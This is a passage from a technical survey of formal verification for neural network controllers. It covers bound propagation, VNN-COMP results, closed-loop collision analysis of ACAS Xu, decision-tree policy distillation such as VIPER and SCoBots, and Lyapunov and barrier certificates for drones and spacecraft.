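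Rounding errors could also make these proofs wrong. The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so the program rounds numbers. It checks the accumulated error every few thousand steps and restarts from the original equations if the error grows too large. Katz and colleagues write that these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee them. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, also handles convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

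### Proving a property with bounds

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. Most of the leading verifiers now rely mainly on bound propagation, which calculates limits on the network's outputs for a whole set of inputs.

The network from the example above, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), also shows how this works. Suppose x ranges from -1 to 1 and the property is that f(x) is at most 1.5. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so a verifier that tracks only their ranges gets an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. But the two units never reach 1 together. If branch and bound splits the input range at 0, one unit is always 0 on each half, so the bound on both halves is 0 + 1 = 1, which proves the property.

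The bounds describe a set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it can't. They prove safety only if this set contains no unsafe outputs. In the example, outputs above 1.5 are unsafe, and the first set, from 0 to 2, includes some of them. The network never produces these, but the bounds don't rule them out, so the verifier has to return "unknown" or split. The verifier can conclude from the bounds alone that the property fails only if the entire set is unsafe.

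Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Instead of a range of numbers, the verifier can bound each unit by a linear function of the input. Between -1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line from (-1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. In the same way, ReLU(-x) ≤ (1 - x)/2. When the verifier adds the two, x cancels out:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 - x)/2 = 1.

This proves the property in one step, because the linear functions preserve the information that one unit falls as the other rises.

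The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1, any such line can serve as the lower bound, and the tool adjusts the slopes α to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to additional variables that carry the information from each split into the bounds. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Reluplex, by contrast, needs long sequences of steps that each depend on the previous one.

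A verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU unit. Splitting inputs works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs each. An image has thousands of pixels, so verifiers usually split ReLU states for large image networks.

### How far the tools have come

The developers of these tools have competed annually in VNN-COMP since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants must choose their tools' settings before the final test sets become public. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports the results of the 2026 edition.

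The ACAS Xu benchmark in this competition has 186 instances, which cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Three tools settled all 186 within the time limit of 116 seconds per instance, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The benchmark includes the instances of properties 1 and 7 that Reluplex had failed to solve. The problem that Katz and colleagues posed in 2017 is now easy for single decisions of these networks.

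Thirteen tools competed. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and none of its answers incurred a penalty. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months, with the coding agent Claude Code doing most of the work.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties concern changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel, and such a small change probably leaves most units in the same state.

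A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Another benchmark contains two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, which their designers had simplified to make verification easier, yet α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 properties for them. These models have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. A tool called Act returned "holds" on all 200 instances, but this is weak evidence that it can handle transformers. The designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly returned "holds" would rarely have lost points.

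On the other benchmarks, eight of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Even when an algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. One remedy would be for verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

Most of these benchmarks are not reinforcement learning policies, although a few check certificates for controllers. Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on policies for balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and flying an aircraft back into formation, all with noise in the sensor readings. The tools differed more on these policies than on property 1 of ACAS Xu, where many had performed about equally well. Bound-propagation tools consistently beat exact solvers as the number of properties grew,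 and α,β-CROWN was among those that scaled best. The methods developed on ACAS Xu therefore also work on small policies trained with reinforcement learning, though policies with memory are still an open problem.

### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

A counterexample such as the one for property 8 is a single input, so engineers can't tell from it whether the network fails only there or in a large region around it. They would need to know this to judge the risk or collect the right data for retraining.

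Preimage enumeration computes the whole set of inputs that lead to an unsafe output. It uses branch and bound to split the input set into pieces. When the property fails on a piece, the verifier records that piece and continues until it has classified the entire input set. The share of unsafe pieces then shows how common the failure is. A shield can also use the resulting map to determine which states to avoid.

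Exact enumeration of the unsafe region is even more demanding than ordinary verification, because the verifier can't stop at the first violation. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took an hour and three quarters on a network for vertical collision avoidance. PREMAP, an approximate method, covered 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds. RF-ProVe, which relies partly on random samples, covered 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent.

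RF-ProVe helps find weak spots but does not provide a strict proof. Even PREMAP leaves almost a tenth of the unsafe region unmarked, so engineers can't assume that an unmarked input is safe.

### From single decisions to whole flights

The properties so far are open-loop. Property 3 guarantees that the network outputs a turn advisory when an intruder is straight ahead, but whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft move and on every later advisory. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the closed-loop property. It requires that aircraft starting more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, outside the system's range, never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

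Bak and Tran made the system's task as easy as they reasonably could. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A real system must handle much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

Their method avoids analysing the weights. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, so that there are finitely many inputs and the program can simply run the network on each. This is the same idea as checking a gridworld state by state, but a full list of flight states would still be very long. Bak and Tran therefore start from the collisions and work backwards:

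1. They divide all possible collision states into about 1.27 million pieces.
2. For each piece and each possible last advisory, they calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They run the networks on the grid points in that region and keep only those where a network really would have issued this advisory.
4. They repeat the last two steps until no earlier states remain or until the aircraft are out of range.

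If no earlier states remain for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a permitted starting state, it has found a flight that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran replay this flight with the original networks, without rounding. If there is no collision, they make the grid finer and try again.

Bak and Tran's search usually found a collision in less than a minute, so they could not prove the system safe. Collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a fast intruder approaches and the system orders a turn as soon as it comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A check of single decisions could easily miss this failure, because the network reacts at the first opportunity. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range as a possible remedy.

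In a more worrying case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from its path. The system then orders a turn back into that path, and the aircraft collide. They would have missed each other without the system. Properties 3 and 4 don't cover this situation because they concern intruders ahead.

The usual measure of collision-avoidance systems can hide this kind of failure because it compares the total number of near-collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system that prevents a thousand near-collisions and causes ten new ones does well on this measure, even if nobody examines those ten.

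### Could simulation have found the collisions?

Bak and Tran ran simulations under the same ideal conditions, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole permitted range. They ran 100 batches for each of two situations, with 1.5 million runs per batch, as many as in the earlier safety assessment. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When the difference in altitude changed, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs. At that rate, roughly 93 out of 100 batches would contain no collision, so an engineer who ran one batch would most likely conclude that the system was safe.

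The simulations were also misleading about which conditions are dangerous. Nearly all the collisions they found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. With changing altitude, the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second in the simulated collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. In another collision from the search, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder's direction passed from -180 to 180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

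These collision rates are not estimates of real risk, because real encounters don't spread evenly over all speeds and angles and the networks were an early prototype. But the simulations show that even 150 million random tests can cover a large set of possible flights poorly.

### The proof that did succeed

Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran repeated the search with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. The search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors and found no collisions, which proved the rounded system safe in this range. The original system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

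The proof holds only for the system with rounded inputs. Between grid points, the original networks may choose other advisories, so the aircraft would also have to round its inputs for the guarantee to apply. Bak and Tran think this approach could be attractive for certification because the loss in performance is usually small and the method works for any type of network.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. At these speeds, two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second and cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time, but their proof doesn't include this.

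Working backwards makes the search fast, but it depends on the simple flight model. An earlier team worked forwards from the starting states of a similar but simpler system, with networks half as wide and two fixed speeds, and their analysis took 227 processor hours. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger system safe in about a minute, using roughly two processor hours. However, the forward method can account for sensor errors and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran assumed did not occur. It also overestimates the set of reachable states, so when a proof fails, the apparent collision may not be real.

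VNN-COMP tests only open-loop properties. A separate competition tests closed-loop behaviour, where a neural network controls a moving system (Sasaki, 2026). Only four tools took part in 2026.

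## Decision trees extracted from Pong and cart-pole agents

A network is hard to verify because its ReLU units can be on or off in so many combinations. An engineer can avoid this by approximating the trained network with a simpler policy, proving properties of that policy, and deploying it instead of the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this with decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*.

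A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each internal node checks one input variable against a threshold, such as whether the ball is more than 12 units from the left wall, and the answer determines the next node. The path ends at a leaf, which contains an action. All inputs that lead to the same leaf form a box, and the thresholds along the path set its sides. A tree with 16 leaves therefore divides the possible inputs into only 16 boxes, with one action each.

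Trees are difficult to train by reinforcement learning. A network is trained through many small corrections, but a small shift in a tree's threshold usually changes no decision, so it gives no indication of which correction would help. Bastani and colleagues therefore train a network by reinforcement learning and then fit a tree to its decisions, a process called distillation.

### How VIPER copies a network

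The simplest method is to record the network's games and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these can take it into states that the network never visited, for which there are no examples. An older algorithm, DAgger, solves this by collecting examples from the tree's own games. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, builds on it:

1. The network plays some games, and the program records the states and the network's actions.
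2. The program fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays some games. For every state it reaches, the program records the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new tree, and returns to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performed best.

VIPER differs from DAgger in how much each example counts. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the network, and let V(s) be the expected return if it follows the network from the start. VIPER gives each state the weight

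w(s) = V(s) - min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. This is the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst action. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the examples, with probabilities proportional to these weights.

Suppose that 100 examples from Pong, a video game version of table tennis, include 90 in which the ball is flying away from the agent. The agent has time to correct a wrong move, so the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9.9, and the weight is the difference, 0.1. In the other 10 examples, the ball is about to pass the paddle. The best action is worth 10 and the worst 9, so the weight is 1. One small tree, A, matches the network in all 90 harmless states but in none of the critical ones. Another, B, matches it in all 10 critical states, and so returns the ball, but makes 30 mistakes in harmless ones. Plain imitation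 would select tree A, which agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for tree B. VIPER would select tree B, because its weighted error is 30 × 0.1 = 3, against 10 × 1 = 10 for tree A.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a corridor has a reward of T behind a side exit near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The best policy is to go left and take the exit. A policy of always going left matches the best policy in every state but one, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly the full reward, even though it differs from the best policy in almost every state.

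Weighting also improves the proven bound on lost return. For a task of T steps, the bound can grow with T² under DAgger, but only with T under the weighted method if the copy is accurate in critical states. The theorem does not cover decision trees, which lack the kind of loss function it requires, so for them VIPER is a well-motivated heuristic. In practice, weighting allowed a much smaller tree. For a perfect score in Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967.

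### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The Atari Pong tree won 21 to 0, the same perfect score as its network. Bastani and colleagues checked its robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the action changes. For a tree, this only requires finding the nearest box of inputs with a different action, which took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a network with the same inputs, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Current verifiers would probably narrow this gap.

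Robustness is an open-loop property, so a robust policy can still lose. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics and could not prove that the tree wins, so they wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the agent moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests.

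To prove that the ball never gets past the paddle, however long the game lasts, Bastani and colleagues reduced the problem to a finite one. The ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel down the screen and back. They therefore only need to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half and moves down, the paddle sends it up again within 40 steps. The ball then bounces off the top, and the same argument applies. Within each of the tree's boxes, the game follows linear equations, so the general-purpose solver Z3 can search for a starting state from which the paddle misses.

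Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two separate fixes. They could either add a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in this situation, or lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9 units, which makes the game easier without changing the policy. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the agent never loses.

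They also trained a network to keep a pole upright on a cart while moving the cart to the right. A tree with one question and two leaves was enough for a perfect score over 200 steps. Z3 proved that the pole stays close to upright for the first ten steps from any start in which the position, angle and both speeds are within 0.05 of zero. Two leaves allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of decisions over ten steps. But the proof replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation. This is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but Bastani and colleagues did not bound its error, so the result is not strictly a proof about the real cart-pole system. It also doesn't establish stability in the control-theory sense, which requires the system to settle at its goal.

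These proofs require known dynamics. They also require symbolic inputs, such as the position and speed of the ball, because a tree that compares single pixels with thresholds would be of little use. If a second network extracts those inputs from a camera image, the proof does not cover that network's errors.

Finally, the proof applies only to the tree. In the simplified Pong game, Z3 found a counterexample on which the tree failed but the original network did not, so the copying had introduced the fault. The network may have other faults that the tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing. This is no problem for an engineer who deploys the tree, but the method doesn't help someone who has to use the network.

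### Reading a tree with hundreds of nodes

The Pong tree has 769 nodes, of which 384 are comparisons and 385 are leaves. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) follows the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton in distinguishing the ability to work out one decision by hand from the ability to read through the whole policy. A person can work out any of the Pong tree's decisions in at most 16 comparisons. But checking whether the policy ever does something foolish means examining hundreds of rules, and a solver is more useful for this than a person reading the tree.

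Kohler and colleagues estimated, without human subjects, how hard it is to follow a policy's individual decisions and to read the whole policy. They rewrote each policy as a plain Python program without loops or hidden operations. They used the time the program took to compute one action as a measure of the first and the program's length as a measure of the second. Trees were faster than small networks, but a network's program could be shorter than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure can show whether a person would notice a fault, though earlier user studies had found trees easier to understand than equations.

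Some policies are short enough to understand completely. Kohler and colleagues print one for mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The program computes three scores from the position p and velocity v and takes the action with the highest:

- accelerate left: 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63
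- accelerate right: -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = -0.5, the left score is highest when v is below about -0.009, and the right score is highest at almost all other velocities. So the car accelerates left if it is already rolling left and right otherwise, which is a sensible way to build up a swing.

Such programs are a simple case of programmatic policies, which can also contain loops and richer calculations. More expressive programs can be shorter, but good ones are harder to find. Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperformed an early system of this kind even on cart-pole.

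### Making the trees smaller

One way to get a readable tree is to limit its size in advance and search for the best tree within that limit. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) does this without copying a neural network. It combines the MDP and the tree into one optimisation problem, whose variables include the test at each node, the action at each leaf, and a number x(s, a) for how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The solver maximises the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a), where r is the expected reward. The constraints require that the agent leave each state as often as it enters it, allowing for the discount, and that x(s, a) be zero unless the tree chooses a in s.

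Vos and Verwer tested trees with seven questions on 13 small MDPs, and in eight of them the tree performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size. On a 12 by 12 frozen lake, where random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, their tree scored 0.68 and a VIPER tree of the same depth scored 0.19. The VIPER tree's teacher was the best policy of any size instead of a network. The teacher often went to the right-hand part of the lake, so the VIPER tree used some of its few leaves to copy decisions there, but it fell into holes before it could reach that part. VIPER's weights don't correct for this because they measure how much a mistake would lower the teacher's score.

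The method's computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Within two hours, the solver proved its tree optimal in seven of the 13 tasks. In tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, VIPER still did better (0.80 against 0.43). The method also needs a complete model of the MDP, while VIPER needs only a simulator.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly by gradient descent, as neural networks are trained. Nothing is lost in copying a trained network into a tree, because the method skips that step. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable methods on a set of control tasks.

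Small trees are harder to obtain when several agents have to cooperate. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, studied a game in which two defenders must cover two targets so that an attacker can't tell which is real. When they ran VIPER separately for each defender, both trees relied mostly on the position of the real target, which leaves the other target uncovered. Their algorithm, MAVIPER, grows the trees together and predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do. Each defender's tree then most often focused on a different target. With at most six questions per decision, MAVIPER's trees kept at least 75 per cent of the networks' performance in most settings when one tree replaced one network.

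### The Pong agent that relied on its opponent's paddle

Pong provides the best evidence that readable policies can reveal something new. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents whose decisions have to pass through concepts that people understand. The agent receives a list of objects with their positions and other properties. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER turns the network into a decision tree.

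Delfosse and colleagues traced how a decision tree for Pong chose its moves and found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. This works because the game's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. In recorded play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

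To test this explanation, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary networks that learn from pixels. The unfamiliar image of a missing paddle might alone confuse a network, but agents also did worse in a second variant, where the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles as important.

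Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. The Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues could not have used the shortcut, because its inputs described only the ball and the agent's own paddle.

A closed-loop proof might not have exposed the policy's shortcut of following the opponent's paddle. If the model of the game includes the usual opponent, the policy returns the ball, and a verifier would correctly report success. Finding the shortcut required a person to see which input the policy used and recognise that it was the wrong one.

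This approach depends on a good list of concepts. The SCoBots in these experiments got almost perfect object data from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues added position errors and hid 5 per cent of the objects, the small networks performed noticeably worse in only one of nine games, but the trees were not tested this way. The trees did worse in six games without the precomputed relations. A list of objects and distances also cannot describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

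### How much performance the trees keep

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are six of the results, as average reward per episode:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | -84 | -86 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
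| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees kept almost all of the reward on simple tasks but lost about half of it on the two robots with legs. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves caused the loss. This fits an earlier result on HalfCheetah, where a tree from Bastani and colleagues kept 96 per cent of a weaker network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. A tree for such tasks apparently cannot be both accurate and small.

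Kohler and colleagues found a similar limit after distilling about 40,000 policies. Fairly simple policies solved their version of Pong, which has 20 input numbers, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. The type of policy that best balanced reward and simplicity also varied by game. It was a tree in Pong and a small network in LunarLander.

Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink their trees afterwards. Their most successful method removes the nodes that the agent uses least and restores them if the reward drops too far. This check is necessary because some rarely used nodes are crucial. VIPER gives extra weight to critical states for the same reason. The CartPole tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 32 leaves averaged a reward of 206, compared with 237 for the full tree. But trees with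 about 120 leaves averaged only 137 to 155, so the effect of pruning is hard to predict. Ringer and Tokic measured readability by counting leaves and did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

A readable policy may also have learned the wrong thing, as the Pong agent did. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, the player crosses a road on which the cars stand still. Human players improved in 13 of 15 games, while every type of agent did worse overall. The tree-based SCoBots' scores fell least, by about 20 per cent. These agents coped well with colour changes, which their inputs leave out, but their scores still fell sharply in many games whose rules or movements had changed. One pixel-based network, IMPALA,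 lost more than half its score in ten of the 15 games, yet its average on the altered games stayed above that of expert humans.

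## Robot and vehicle controllers proved stable or safe

Bastani and colleagues proved that their decision tree keeps a pole upright on a cart for ten steps. Extending such a proof means covering more sequences of decisions, and it still applies only to a fixed number of steps. Control engineers avoid this limit with a method that dates from the 1890s. They look for a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state, and check how this number changes in a single step. If it changes in the right way from every state in a region, they can draw a conclusion about all future time. The method doesn't require a simple policy, so researchers have applied it to neural networks that control drones, vehicles and spacecraft.

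### How one step can cover all future time

A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from settling at its goal, much as energy measures how far a swinging pendulum is from coming to rest. It has to meet two conditions:

- V is zero at the goal and positive in every other state.
- From every state x in the region, the policy leads to a next state x′ with V(x′) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

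The region usually consists of all states in which V is below some limit. Because V falls at every step, the system can't leave the region, so the second condition applies at every later step. After t steps, V is at most (1 - κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the goal. Engineers call the region a region of attraction.

Suppose that x is a cart's distance from its goal, with negative numbers to the left of it. The model is x′ = x + u, where u is the movement that the policy commands, and the policy is u = -0.5x. With V = x²,

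V(x′) - V(x) = (0.5x)² - x² = -0.75x².

V falls by three quarters at each step wherever the cart is, which proves without any simulation that the cart approaches the goal from any distance.

Now suppose the real motor is five times as strong as the model assumes. Then x′ = x - 2.5x = -1.5x. The cart overshoots the goal and ends up farther away on the other side, and V grows by 1.25x² at each step. The proof, though correct for the model, doesn't apply to this cart.

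A barrier function B proves safety rather than stability, by separating the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. B is at most some limit in every starting state and above that limit in every unsafe state, and no step takes B from at or below the limit to above it. If the cart starts within 5 metres of its goal, and every position 10 or more metres away is unsafe, B = x² with a limit of 25 works. These conditions don't require the system to make progress towards its goal. A Lyapunov function guarantees progress but doesn't rule out a collision on the way.

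### Training a certificate on its own counterexamples

For a cart on a line, x² is an easy guess. For more complicated systems, engineers traditionally searched for V among polynomials, which often yields small regions or no valid function. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network to serve as V. Their method alternates between a learner and a falsifier:

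1. The learner samples states and adjusts both V and the controller to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at these states.
2. The falsifier, a solver called dReal, searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the learner continues. If it establishes that none exists, the certificate is valid.

The network that proposes V can be wrong, because the solver, dReal, checks every proposal. When dReal finds no violation, that result is reliable. It sometimes returns a false counterexample because it tolerates a small numerical error, but this only adds a harmless training sample. The search leaves out a tiny ball around the goal, where V and its rate of change are so close to zero that numerical errors would matter.

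The learner may also correct only the counterexamples it receives. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this can happen when it receives one or two at a time, and the solver then finds new violations right next to those points. Adding nearby points to each counterexample helps.

Chang and colleagues tested four systems and certified regions several times larger than those of a standard linear design. Nearly all the controllers were linear, so neural networks were used mostly for the certificates. They relaxed the conditions slightly for two of the systems, a hovering fan with six state variables and a two-link arm with four, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of errors and reproducibility problems with this method on systems with more than two state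 variables.

The approach is still used for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to confirm a certificate for a controller that stabilises a chaotic system. The controller and the certificate each had one hidden layer of 80 units.

### A drone that sees with six laser beams

Yang and colleagues sped up the loop by keeping the slow solver out of training. During training, they look for counterexamples with a quick gradient search, which can miss some. They run α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation verifier that won VNN-COMP, only after training.

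Yang and colleagues also weaken the condition the verifier must prove. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box around the goal, including corners outside the region of attraction. The new condition requires V to fall and the next state to stay in the box only where V is at or below the limit. States above the limit lie outside the region, and the proof does not cover them. The old requirement was unworkable for a drone because the search kept finding violations throughout training.

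Their hardest system is a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and must hold a constant height. A second network estimates the drone's state from its only sensor, a lidar with six beams. The certificate therefore covers eight variables, four for the drone's height, tilt and speeds and four for the errors in their estimates. Both networks have two hidden layers of eight units, and V is a quadratic function.

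*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes such networks easier to verify. The method divides the box into small pieces, calculates the verifier's bound for each piece during training, adjusts the networks to improve these bounds, and splits any piece that remains difficult. The verifier later starts from the same pieces. The table compares verification times and the volumes of the certified regions.

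| System | Variables | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Increase in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Drone, state known | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

In eight dimensions, a 164-fold increase in volume makes the region only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The larger region still fills just 0.1 per cent of the box, which itself allows the drone to be at most 10 centimetres too high or too low. The controller may well work over a larger region than the certified one, since in simulations Yang and colleagues' drone usually recovered from states far outside it. But to certify even this small region, the verifier had to examine 2.7 billion pieces, and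 without the pieces from training it hadn't finished after 12 hours.

### Docking a spacecraft in five stages

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) proves progress and safety together. The controller has to dock one spacecraft with another without breaking a speed limit, which becomes stricter as the spacecraft gets closer. The state has four variables, which give the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane.

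The researchers first trained networks of several sizes with ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 docking approaches with each. Most networks learned to dock reliably, but their safety varied erratically. A network with two layers of 32 units kept to the speed limit in only 5 per cent of runs, one with two layers of 64 did so in every run, and one with two layers of 200 did so in 92 per cent.

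The certificate V is at most 1 in every starting state and above 1 in every unsafe state. Whenever the spacecraft is outside the docking zone and V is at most 1, the next step must either lower V by at least 0.0000001 or reach the zone. V has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever and the spacecraft must eventually dock. The spacecraft can't become unsafe on the way because V would have to rise above 1. The proof doesn't give a useful maximum docking time, however. At the guaranteed rate, V could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0, whereas successful approaches in simulation typically took 50 to 60 steps.

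Mandal and colleagues set V by hand inside the docking zone and in the unsafe states, so the network only had to learn the values in between. Within a 12-hour limit, a single certificate still worked only for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. They then built a chain of controllers in which the first docks from nearby, the second brings the spacecraft from further away into the region certified for the first, and so on. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis and took about 5.7 hours to train and verify.

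Each controller has two hidden layers of 20 units, and each certificate has two hidden layers of 30 units. The counterexample loop retrains the controller along with the certificate, so the guarantee applies to the retrained controllers, not to the original network produced by reinforcement learning.

### Certificates for random dynamics

Random wind or sensor noise can make V rise at some steps even under a good policy, so V is required to fall only on average. This makes V a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose V(x) = x² and a random push moves the cart by 1 to the left or right at each step, so that x′ = 0.5x ± 1. The expected value of V(x′) is 0.25x² + 1, which is at least 2 below V(x) whenever the cart is 2 or more from its goal. The cart therefore gets within 2 of the goal with probability 1, and from a distance of 10,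 where V = 100, this takes at most 50 steps on average. The pushes keep it from settling at the goal. If V is never negative, never rises on average, is at most 1 at the start and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most one in 100. Krishnendu Chatterjee and co-authors adapted the learner and verifier loop to such functions in 2023. A guarantee of one in a million requires V to reach a million in unsafe states, and such steep functions are hard to verify, so in 2025 Thom Badings and co-authors proposed learning the logarithm of V instead.

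### Following every run forward

An engineer who needs a guarantee for only a few seconds, or who can't find a certificate, can use forward reachability instead. The verifier takes the set of all permitted starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It repeats this until the time limit. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

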